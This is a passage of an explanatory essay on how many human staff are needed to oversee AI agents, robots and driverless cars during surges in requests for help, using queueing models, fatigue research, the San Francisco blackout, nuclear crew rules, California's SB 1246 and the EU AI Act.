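Forecasting a surge can make up for some of the delay in bringing in more people. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated an intensive care unit where extra nurses arrived two hours after a manager asked for them. During a sharp rise in demand, a manager who waited for a shortage before asking ended up 35 nurse-hours short over a day. A method that forecast patients' needs and allowed for uncertainty in the forecast reduced the shortage to 24 nurse-hours. But the method relied on data about patients who were getting worse, and a power cut or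 a faulty software update may come without such warning.

Some requests also come back. *Queue & AI* (2026) is a mathematical model of a team that checks AI's work, in which mistakes the reviewers miss can return to the team as complaints or repairs. If one in five of the invented company's answered requests comes back, the load rises from 10 to 12.5. Thirteen staff would then be busy 96% of the time, and the average wait would climb from 11 seconds towards three and a half minutes. If one in four comes back, the load is 13.3, which is more than thirteen staff can handle, so the backlog grows without limit. People who have had no answer may also ask again, and somebody has to sort out the duplicates.

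Tired staff have a similar effect. If they take 20% longer over each request, the load becomes 12 and the average wait rises to about 100 seconds, nine times what it was. Small changes matter this much because 13 people had little time to spare. Staff also need breaks. If each person rests ten minutes an hour, the company needs 16 people on shift to keep 13 answering requests.

Researchers have only begun to include fatigue in such models. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models people who take over difficult cases from an AI system, assumes that their work is always perfect and leaves to future research the possibility that they slow down or make more mistakes as the backlog grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) does include fatigue in people who review AI agents' actions. It found that safety was greatest when the system referred only some actions to the reviewer, because each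 referral used up attention and made careless approval more likely. Adding staff therefore has an advantage over allowing a longer queue, because each person has fewer requests to deal with.

### Requests that arrive together

The figure of 13 staff depends on the assumption that the 300 requests are independent. When they are, the number of people needed at any moment varies around the load by roughly the square root of the load. Planners therefore often use the square-root rule:

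Staff = load + safety factor × √load

With a safety factor of 1, the rule gives 3.4, 13.2 and 24.5 people for the company's three loads, close to the 4, 13 and 25 from Erlang C.

Demand in real services usually varies more than this. According to *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023), which uses data from New York City's 311 call centre, the square-root rule then leaves a service short of staff. The paper found that the variation in demand tends to grow faster than the square root of average demand but more slowly than average demand itself, so the safety margin should do the same. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) proposes basing the margin on the variation a service has recorded, which is only useful if the records include a surge.

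The number of staff needed also depends on whether busy hours tend to come in a row. Staff can catch up when a quiet hour follows a busy one, but when another busy hour follows, the backlog carries over into it. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) offers a staffing rule for demand that clusters in this way, and says earlier research had paid such demand relatively little attention.

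The most extreme case is many requests at the same instant. Daw and colleagues warn that planners who treat batches as a higher request rate will always have too few staff. They give a formula for how much the number of busy staff would vary if there were always enough people:

Variance = load × (batch size + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose the company's load is still 10, but the requests arrive in batches of 20. The variance is 105 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 10, compared with 3 for independent requests. With the same safety factor of 1, the company needs 20 staff instead of 13. This figure is rough because surges with a shared cause are usually rare, and Daw and colleagues caution that the method may be unreliable when batches are rare.

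An estimate for driverless cars shows how much staffing needs can depend on whether requests for help are independent. In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) used Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators would be needed if every vehicle in the United States were automated. If each vehicle asked for help once in 397 hours and each request took five minutes, about 19,000 operators could cover the country, including all shifts and days off. Making the target for unanswered requests ten million times stricter would take only 6.3% more operators, because independent requests from so many vehicles arrive at a very steady rate.

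Goodall also tested an emergency, such as a terrorist attack, that put a million extra vehicles on the roads at the busiest hour. On the night shift, 57% of requests had to wait, for an average of eight seconds. But the test assumed that each vehicle still asked for help at its usual rate, and the problem in the San Francisco blackout was that cars asked far more often than usual. Goodall's operators could handle only about 6% more than the normal peak load. If every vehicle asked for help twice as often at the daytime peak, the operators would fall behind by about 1,000 requests a minute.

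### How busy people can be

Erlang C predicts how long requests wait, but it includes no limit on how hard people can work. In one example from Gans and colleagues, 100 call-centre agents handle enough calls to occupy 95 people full-time, so each agent is busy 95% of the time. This pace is bearable because the centre employs 200 agents and each spends only half the day on the phone. In a six-hour emergency, there may be nobody to relieve the people on duty.

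The 13 and 25 staff in the invented surge would be busy 77% and 80% of the time. People who supervise several vehicles seem to have trouble at lower levels than that. In the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, performance fell when people were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below 70% would take 15 people instead of 13, and 29 instead of 25. The 70% figure is only a rough guide, since answering short requests is different from managing a group of drones.

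There is some evidence that busy people also respond more slowly. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) describes an experiment in which 74 people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles. The busier they were, the longer they took to notice that a vehicle had a problem. A computer model that included this effect matched the results better than one without it. Erlang C leaves it out, so the formula probably underestimates how long problems wait when staff have to find them for themselves.

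Having too little to do can also cause trouble. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched three to nine simulated automated vehicles and passed any that needed help to a separate operator. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to refer vehicles that did not need help. Nobody watched more than nine, so the experiment does not show how many vehicles would overwhelm people. It also left out helping the vehicles, which is most of the work in a surge.

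A company can set its own limit by measuring how well its reviewers keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load for each person who oversees AI agents, based on measures such as how long items have been waiting in the queue and how many planted errors reviewers catch.

### Whether to pay for the peak all year

The simplest way to be ready is to keep 13 people on duty all the time. This is worth the money if:

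Yearly cost of the extra staff < surges per year × harm that the extra staff prevent in each surge

Keeping nine extra people on duty around the clock takes 78,840 hours of work a year, which costs about $3.2 million at $40 an hour. They are needed for only six hours of the year. They would prevent almost all of the roughly 13,000 hours of waiting, so the expense is justified if delaying one request by an hour does more than about $240 of harm. The harm is probably less than that when an agent is waiting to rename some files, but it could be much more when a vehicle is blocking an ambulance. On ordinary days the 13 people would be busy only 15% of the time, and might start to intervene when they didn't need to.

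Paying extra people only when they are needed can be much cheaper. At double pay, nine people for six hours would cost $4,320, not counting the cost of training them and keeping them available. In *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate*, Yang and Shen (2026) study a similar plan, in which a manager chooses the regular staff well in advance, then adds more expensive staff just before a shift, when it is clearer how busy the shift will be. The aim is to minimise the total cost of both groups plus a penalty for poor service. Yang and Shen use simulation instead of a formula such as Erlang C, partly because a queue may not settle into its long-run pattern within one shift. In a case study based on real data about nurses, their method cost 8% to 13% less than a leading alternative.

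Their method assumes that the manager knows how likely each level of demand is, and learns the actual level before the shift starts. A hospital with years of admission records can come close to meeting these assumptions, but a company that has never had a surge cannot, and the answer depends heavily on what it doesn't know. If the surge comes once in ten years instead of every year, the break-even harm rises from about $240 to $2,400 per hour of delay. If it comes every year but lasts 12 hours, total waiting time quadruples and the break-even harm falls to about $60. These two estimates differ by a factor of 40, and a company might have no good reason to prefer either.

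A few years without a surge would not rule out future ones. If surges come once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in a given five years is about 37%. Past surges may also be a poor guide to future ones if the company has since added machines or moved them all to the same software.

The harm from delay is uncertain too. The calculation treats every hour of delay as equally bad, but a thousand one-minute waits may do no damage, while a single 17-hour wait, which is about the same total delay, may be a disaster. An average also doesn't show who is harmed. Some of the harm may fall on people outside the company, as it did on San Francisco's emergency crews, and a company that counts only its own losses will then hire too few people even if it predicts the surge correctly.

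## Standby staff, limits on demand and practice

Keeping 13 people on duty all year for one six-hour surge is expensive, so organisations look for cheaper ways to prepare. They can arrange for extra people to come in, reduce the number of requests that reach people, or keep their staff in practice.

### People in reserve

Standby staff are qualified people who are not currently handling requests but have agreed to start within a stated time if called. Mission control used them during the shuttle's hydraulic leak. According to Woods and Patterson, on-call controllers learned about the mission before anything went wrong so that they could help sooner if needed.

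Without this preparation, someone who arrives an hour into a fault has to ask busy colleagues what failed, what they have tried and what they plan to do next. Woods and Patterson also watched 16 shift handovers during one shuttle mission. Updates relied heavily on what the incoming controllers already knew, and a missed update could leave them unprepared. Woods told Ohio State News that NASA updated its incoming workers very well, so it was probably better at this than most organisations.

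Suppose each of the nine extra people at the invented company needs a ten-minute briefing. If one of the four people on duty briefs them separately, it takes 90 minutes, enough time for that person to answer 45 requests. Briefing all nine together takes ten minutes, enough time to answer five. Even the separate briefings are worthwhile, because each newcomer can then answer 30 requests an hour. But if the work is one hard problem instead of many small ones, the others may solve it before a newcomer who needs an hour of explanation can contribute anything.

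Infection Control Today describes two habits that made handovers safer in the industries Woods and his colleagues studied. The outgoing person kept responsibility until the handover was complete, and stayed to deal with any crisis that began during it. Coworkers also listened in, as on mission control's voice loops, and could correct mistakes.

US nuclear plants keep a minimum crew on shift and can call in more staff in an emergency. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. Emergency guidance written after Three Mile Island listed which extra staff a plant should be able to bring in within 30 minutes and which within 60. A 2019 revision extended these times to 60 and 90 minutes, so the crew on shift has to keep the plant safe without that help for the first hour or more.

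Software companies also keep engineers on call, and some limit how much work each can get. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, recommends that nobody spend more than a quarter of their time on call, so a team that always has two people on call needs at least eight members. The book also sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an incident takes about six hours to fix, investigate and write up. A team that keeps exceeding this limit has evidence, before a major outage, that it needs more people or more reliable software.

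Under the same rule, the invented company would need 36 people in its rotation to have nine on standby at all times. Some of the nine may also fail to answer the phone. If each person on standby has a 75% chance of being able to start on time, then with 12 on standby, nine will start on time on average, but there is a 35% chance that fewer than nine will. With 15 on standby, that chance falls to about 6%.

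This calculation assumes that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons. A storm that stops the machines may also close the roads, and a blackout may cut off the phones the company uses to call people in. The reserve is more dependable if some members live elsewhere and can work from there. Outside contractors may be fully booked, as some were during the autumn 2026 cyberattacks.

### Limiting the demand

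A company can also limit how many machines each person looks after. The "fan-out" formula does this for independent requests, but a company that wants to be ready for all its machines to ask at once needs a stricter limit:

Most machines per person = longest acceptable wait for an answer ÷ time per request

In the earlier example, each delivery robot needed a minute of help every half hour, so one person could look after at most 31. If all the robots might stop together and none can wait more than ten minutes, the limit falls to ten per person. The company then needs about three times as many people, who will have little to do on most days.

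Regulators can impose a similar limit. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the agency can restrict the size of a company's driverless fleet, or where and in what weather it operates, when public safety requires it.

Reducing the number of machines that one event can affect is often cheaper. In the invented company, a faulty software update might add 240 requests an hour to the usual 60. If the company updates a tenth of its machines first, the same fault adds only 24. The four people on duty can handle the resulting 84 requests an hour with an average wait of about 43 seconds, and the company can cancel the rest of the update. Updating in stages does not help with a storm or a power cut, because the company cannot control how many machines those affect at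 once.

When a surge begins, many requests may need the same answer. If 240 of the 300 requests an hour come from one known fault, a single decision could settle those 240, leaving the usual 60. Waymo's setting for marking a blackout works similarly. But some requests that look the same may need a different answer. If five of the 240 are unsafe, reviewers who check each request and catch 80% of the unsafe ones would let one through, while a blanket approval would let through all five. The company could reduce this risk by applying the decision to ten requests first and checking the results.

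The company can also stop giving the machines new work. Suppose jobs start at a steady rate, each lasts 30 minutes, and a machine sends no requests after its job ends. Once the company stops assigning new jobs, requests fall steadily from 300 an hour to none over 30 minutes. The table shows the effect if the four people on duty get no help.

| When new jobs stop | Largest backlog | Backlog cleared |
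|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes into the surge | 87 requests | About 1.5 hours after the start |
| 1 hour into the surge | 207 requests | About 3 hours after the start |
| Never | 1,080 requests | 24 hours after the start |

Stopping new jobs after an hour still prevents most of the backlog, but stopping after 20 minutes is much better. Managers may hesitate that early because they do not yet know how bad the problem is. They could set a rule in advance that new jobs stop whenever a request has waited five minutes, and give someone on every shift the authority to apply it. An unnecessary stop would lose the company some business, but it can resume new jobs within minutes if the queue clears.

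The most reliable limit on demand is a safe state, in which a machine can wait harmlessly without a person's help. A parked delivery robot, for example, may be able to wait all night. The machine also has to reach this state by itself, because otherwise, in a surge, machines that are not yet safe would have to queue for a person to guide them there.

Some machines can't be made safe just by shutting them down. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Three Mile Island, the operators made their worst mistakes after the reactor had shut down.

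A machine's location can also determine whether it is safe to stop. In August 2025 a driverless car became stranded near an active grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office.

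Stopping can also take away a service that people need. If a city relies on robotaxis, suspending them during an evacuation would strand people who have no other car. A company in that position should plan to keep part of its service running, with enough staff to support that part.

### Keeping people able to take over

Extra staff and fewer requests help little if nobody can do the work well. One remedy is adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between the computer and the person as conditions change. It could return some work to people in quiet periods to keep them alert and their skills fresh, then take it back when they are busy.

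*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collected experiments from a US Navy research programme on this idea. In one, volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch malfunctions the computer missed. They caught about 32% of these, compared with over 75% when they watched the gauges themselves. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Eight pilots did better, but their rate also dropped, from about 70% to 55%.

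The researchers then tested whether a period of manual work would help. Eighteen volunteers used the simulator for three half-hour sessions. Some had the computer's help with the gauges throughout, while others might have to watch them alone for ten minutes in the middle. In the ten minutes after the computer took over again, those who had done the manual work caught about 60% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 30% for those who hadn't.

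Ten minutes of manual work in an hour and a half roughly doubled the number of malfunctions people caught. The benefit shrank over the next half hour, but in a later experiment a second manual spell helped sustain it. Experienced pilots benefited too. Giving a manual spell only to people who had been catching fewer than 57% of malfunctions worked about as well as giving one to everyone.

In another experiment, volunteers could hand the steering to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in a 20-minute session. In preliminary results, performance was worse with more switches. The decline was smaller when people chose when to switch than when the computer imposed the same schedule.

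These experiments are encouraging, but they mostly measured whether people noticed malfunctions, not whether they could take over in an emergency. The computer also missed malfunctions often enough that researchers could study the misses within minutes. These results don't show how much ten minutes of manual work would help a supervisor whose automation fails once a year.

The experiments also gave the gauges back to people without waiting for a quiet period. In a real control room, a fixed schedule might return a task just as something else went wrong, which would make the adaptive automation clumsy. A safer system would offer the task when little is happening and let the operator postpone it.

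Manual practice requires spare staff time. In the invented job from the start of this discussion, routine work took 20% of a person's time with automation and 60% without it. Someone who supervises one such job has time to do it by hand for an hour. Someone who supervises four is already busy 80% of the time, and doing one of the jobs by hand would raise that to 120%. A company that uses automation to give each person as many jobs as possible therefore leaves no time for practice.

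Drills are the only safe way to practise for most emergencies. They work best when they vary, since the pilots in Casner's study struggled when abnormal events did not begin as they had in training. Google's engineers hold sessions in which one person acts out a past incident and another diagnoses it. They also recommend that each engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who are rarely on call lose confidence and knowledge.

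The same applies to standby staff elsewhere. To keep an active licence, US nuclear operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. They also take an operating test every year. The invented company could give everyone on its standby list similar practice by rotating ordinary shifts among them. Each person would regularly handle real requests, though not at the rate of a surge.

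### What the rules require

Rules can set how many people are required, how fast they must respond, or what they must be able to do. The table compares three sets of rules on these points.

| Rules | Number of people | Response time | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | A minimum licensed crew per shift | Arrival times for extra emergency staff | Licences, yearly tests and regular shifts |
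| California driverless vehicles | No fixed number | 30 seconds for calls from emergency crews | Training and licence requirements for remote staff |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None in most cases | None | Training, competence and authority to intervene |

A minimum crew requirement is easy to check, but it may not suit a new kind of plant. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, recognised that advanced reactors and more automation might change the size and make-up of crews, but its staffing rule was based on existing types of reactor. The rule does not provide for a control room that runs more than two reactors.

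Companies can ask for an exemption, and *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) sets out how the NRC should judge these requests. NuScale, whose design runs up to twelve small reactors from one control room, first proposed a crew of six and tested the plan with operators in a simulator.

A newer set of rules, Part 53, no longer treats such plants as exceptions. An early NRC draft replaced the fixed numbers with performance-based staffing requirements. Reviewers following the guidance in NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* ask whether the proposed minimum staff can maintain the plant's safety functions in every mode of operation.

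This is a better question than whether the plant has four operators, but the answer depends on which events the test includes. A crew of six might easily handle a fault in one of twelve reactors but be overwhelmed by an earthquake that disturbs all twelve, so the test needs to include an event like the earthquake.

California's Senate Bill 1246 at first required one remote assistant or driver for every three driverless passenger vehicles. Amendments eased this to one for every five, according to the California Legislature, and the final law has no ratio. At one to three, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 remote staff on duty, while Waymo had about 70. If each request took 30 seconds, every car could request help 40 times an hour before the 1,000 staff fell behind. That capacity would cover almost any surge, but most of the staff would be idle nearly all the time.

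Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio did not account for how often vehicles request help. The criticism is fair, but an average number of requests per hour would also be misleading, because it is a poor guide to how many requests would come in during a blackout.

The state relies mainly on response times instead. The DMV's April 2026 rules require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also order driverless vehicles out of an area, and companies must pass the order to their fleets within two minutes.

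GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the new law, which takes effect in July 2028. The law requires companies to have enough remote assistants to respond immediately whenever a vehicle needs them, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that might happen at once. Each company works out this number through its own planning, so a company that overlooks something that makes many vehicles need help at the same time could formally meet the requirement and still run short of capacity.

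The law exempts companies from the staffing duty when a wider telecommunications failure outside their control cuts off a vehicle. This is reasonable, because adding assistants does not help if none of them can reach the car. But the San Francisco blackout also disrupted phone networks, so the exemption could apply in the kind of event the law is meant for.

In a "fleetwide emergency", companies must tell local authorities where the affected vehicles are and send technicians to those that nobody can move remotely. An earlier draft of the law applied these duties to any event that might affect several vehicles. Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that this could overload officials with notices of minor incidents. The final law covers only events that affect a substantial number of vehicles in one area, so it is less likely to give emergency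 dispatchers extra work when they are busiest.

Courts will be able to fine companies up to $10,000 for each vehicle that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes, and up to $5,000 for failing to send technicians as required. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician. A dispatcher stuck on hold for 53 minutes, as one was during the blackout, might not be able to make that request, so the fine depends partly on companies obeying the separate 30-second rule. Companies must certify that they comply with that rule to renew their permits.

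The EU AI Act covers overseers' competence in more detail than staffing. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. The Act sets a minimum number of people only for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces. At least two people must generally confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it.

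The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some AI in critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. A power company could comply by giving one well-trained person the authority to stop an AI system, even if that person would have 20 other things to do in an emergency. The duty to provide "necessary support" might cover this problem, but the Act does not specify how many colleagues that means.

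None of these measures reliably reveals a shortage on an ordinary day. A crew may be fully staffed and competent but still too small for a surge. Response times reveal a constant staff shortage, but they can look good until a surge begins.

Quarterly response figures can look good even after a surge. With four people on duty, the invented company answers about 89% of requests within 30 seconds in an ordinary quarter. In a quarter with the six-hour surge, it still answers about 88% that quickly, although many requests wait for hours. California's new law requires the DMV to publish quarterly statistics on how companies respond to incidents. These statistics will be much more useful if they include the longest waits.

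A realistic test is more likely to reveal a shortage in advance. The NRC comes closest to this, because it can require evidence that a crew can cope with events that have not happened yet. California could ask for similar evidence in the "safety case" that companies now submit for a permit, which must cover at least 14 areas, according to Inside Global Tech.

### A staffing test

An operator can run such a test without waiting for a regulator to require it. The first step is to list events that could make many machines need help at once, such as a software update, a power cut, a lost network connection or a failure at an AI provider. Staff who have dealt with small incidents may know of others. Any rule that sends every uncertain case to a person deserves particular attention.

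The operator then estimates the load from each event. Suppose the invented company has 200 machines. A faulty update might affect them all and make each request help every 40 minutes. That is 300 requests an hour, and at two minutes each the load is 10. A power cut might affect only 60 machines, but if each requests help every ten minutes and takes three minutes to help, the load is 18. The power cut would need more people even though it affects fewer machines. Since these figures are guesses, the company should try a high and a low estimate for each.

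Next, the operator measures how long it takes to get help, from the first unusual request until the extra staff begin to answer requests. It might take 10 minutes to notice the surge, 5 to decide to call people, 30 for them to arrive and 15 to brief them, which adds up to an hour. In the case of the faulty update, the longest wait would then be 36 minutes, for a request that arrives 24 minutes into the surge and gets an answer just as the nine extra people start.

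If no request can wait more than ten minutes, the nine people have to start within about 17 minutes. An automatic alert, staff who can log in from home and a short written briefing might make this possible. Otherwise the company has to limit demand during the first hour or keep more people on duty.

The company should then rehearse the surge without warning the staff, preferably at night or on a holiday. It can send them simulated requests at the estimated rate while a separate team handles the real ones. Some of the simulated requests should be unsafe, to test whether staff still check requests properly under pressure. In one rehearsal the usual phone system should be unavailable, and in another the first explanation of the fault should be wrong. If the plan is to stop new work, the person on shift should have to make that decision.

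Finally, the company records the longest wait, how many people came and how many unsafe requests they approved. It has to count requests that never got an answer, because a caller who hangs up after 40 minutes would otherwise be left out. If the longest wait exceeds the limit, the company can add staff, call them in faster or run fewer machines, and then repeat the rehearsal. It should also repeat the rehearsal when the fleet grows or more machines start to depend on the same software.
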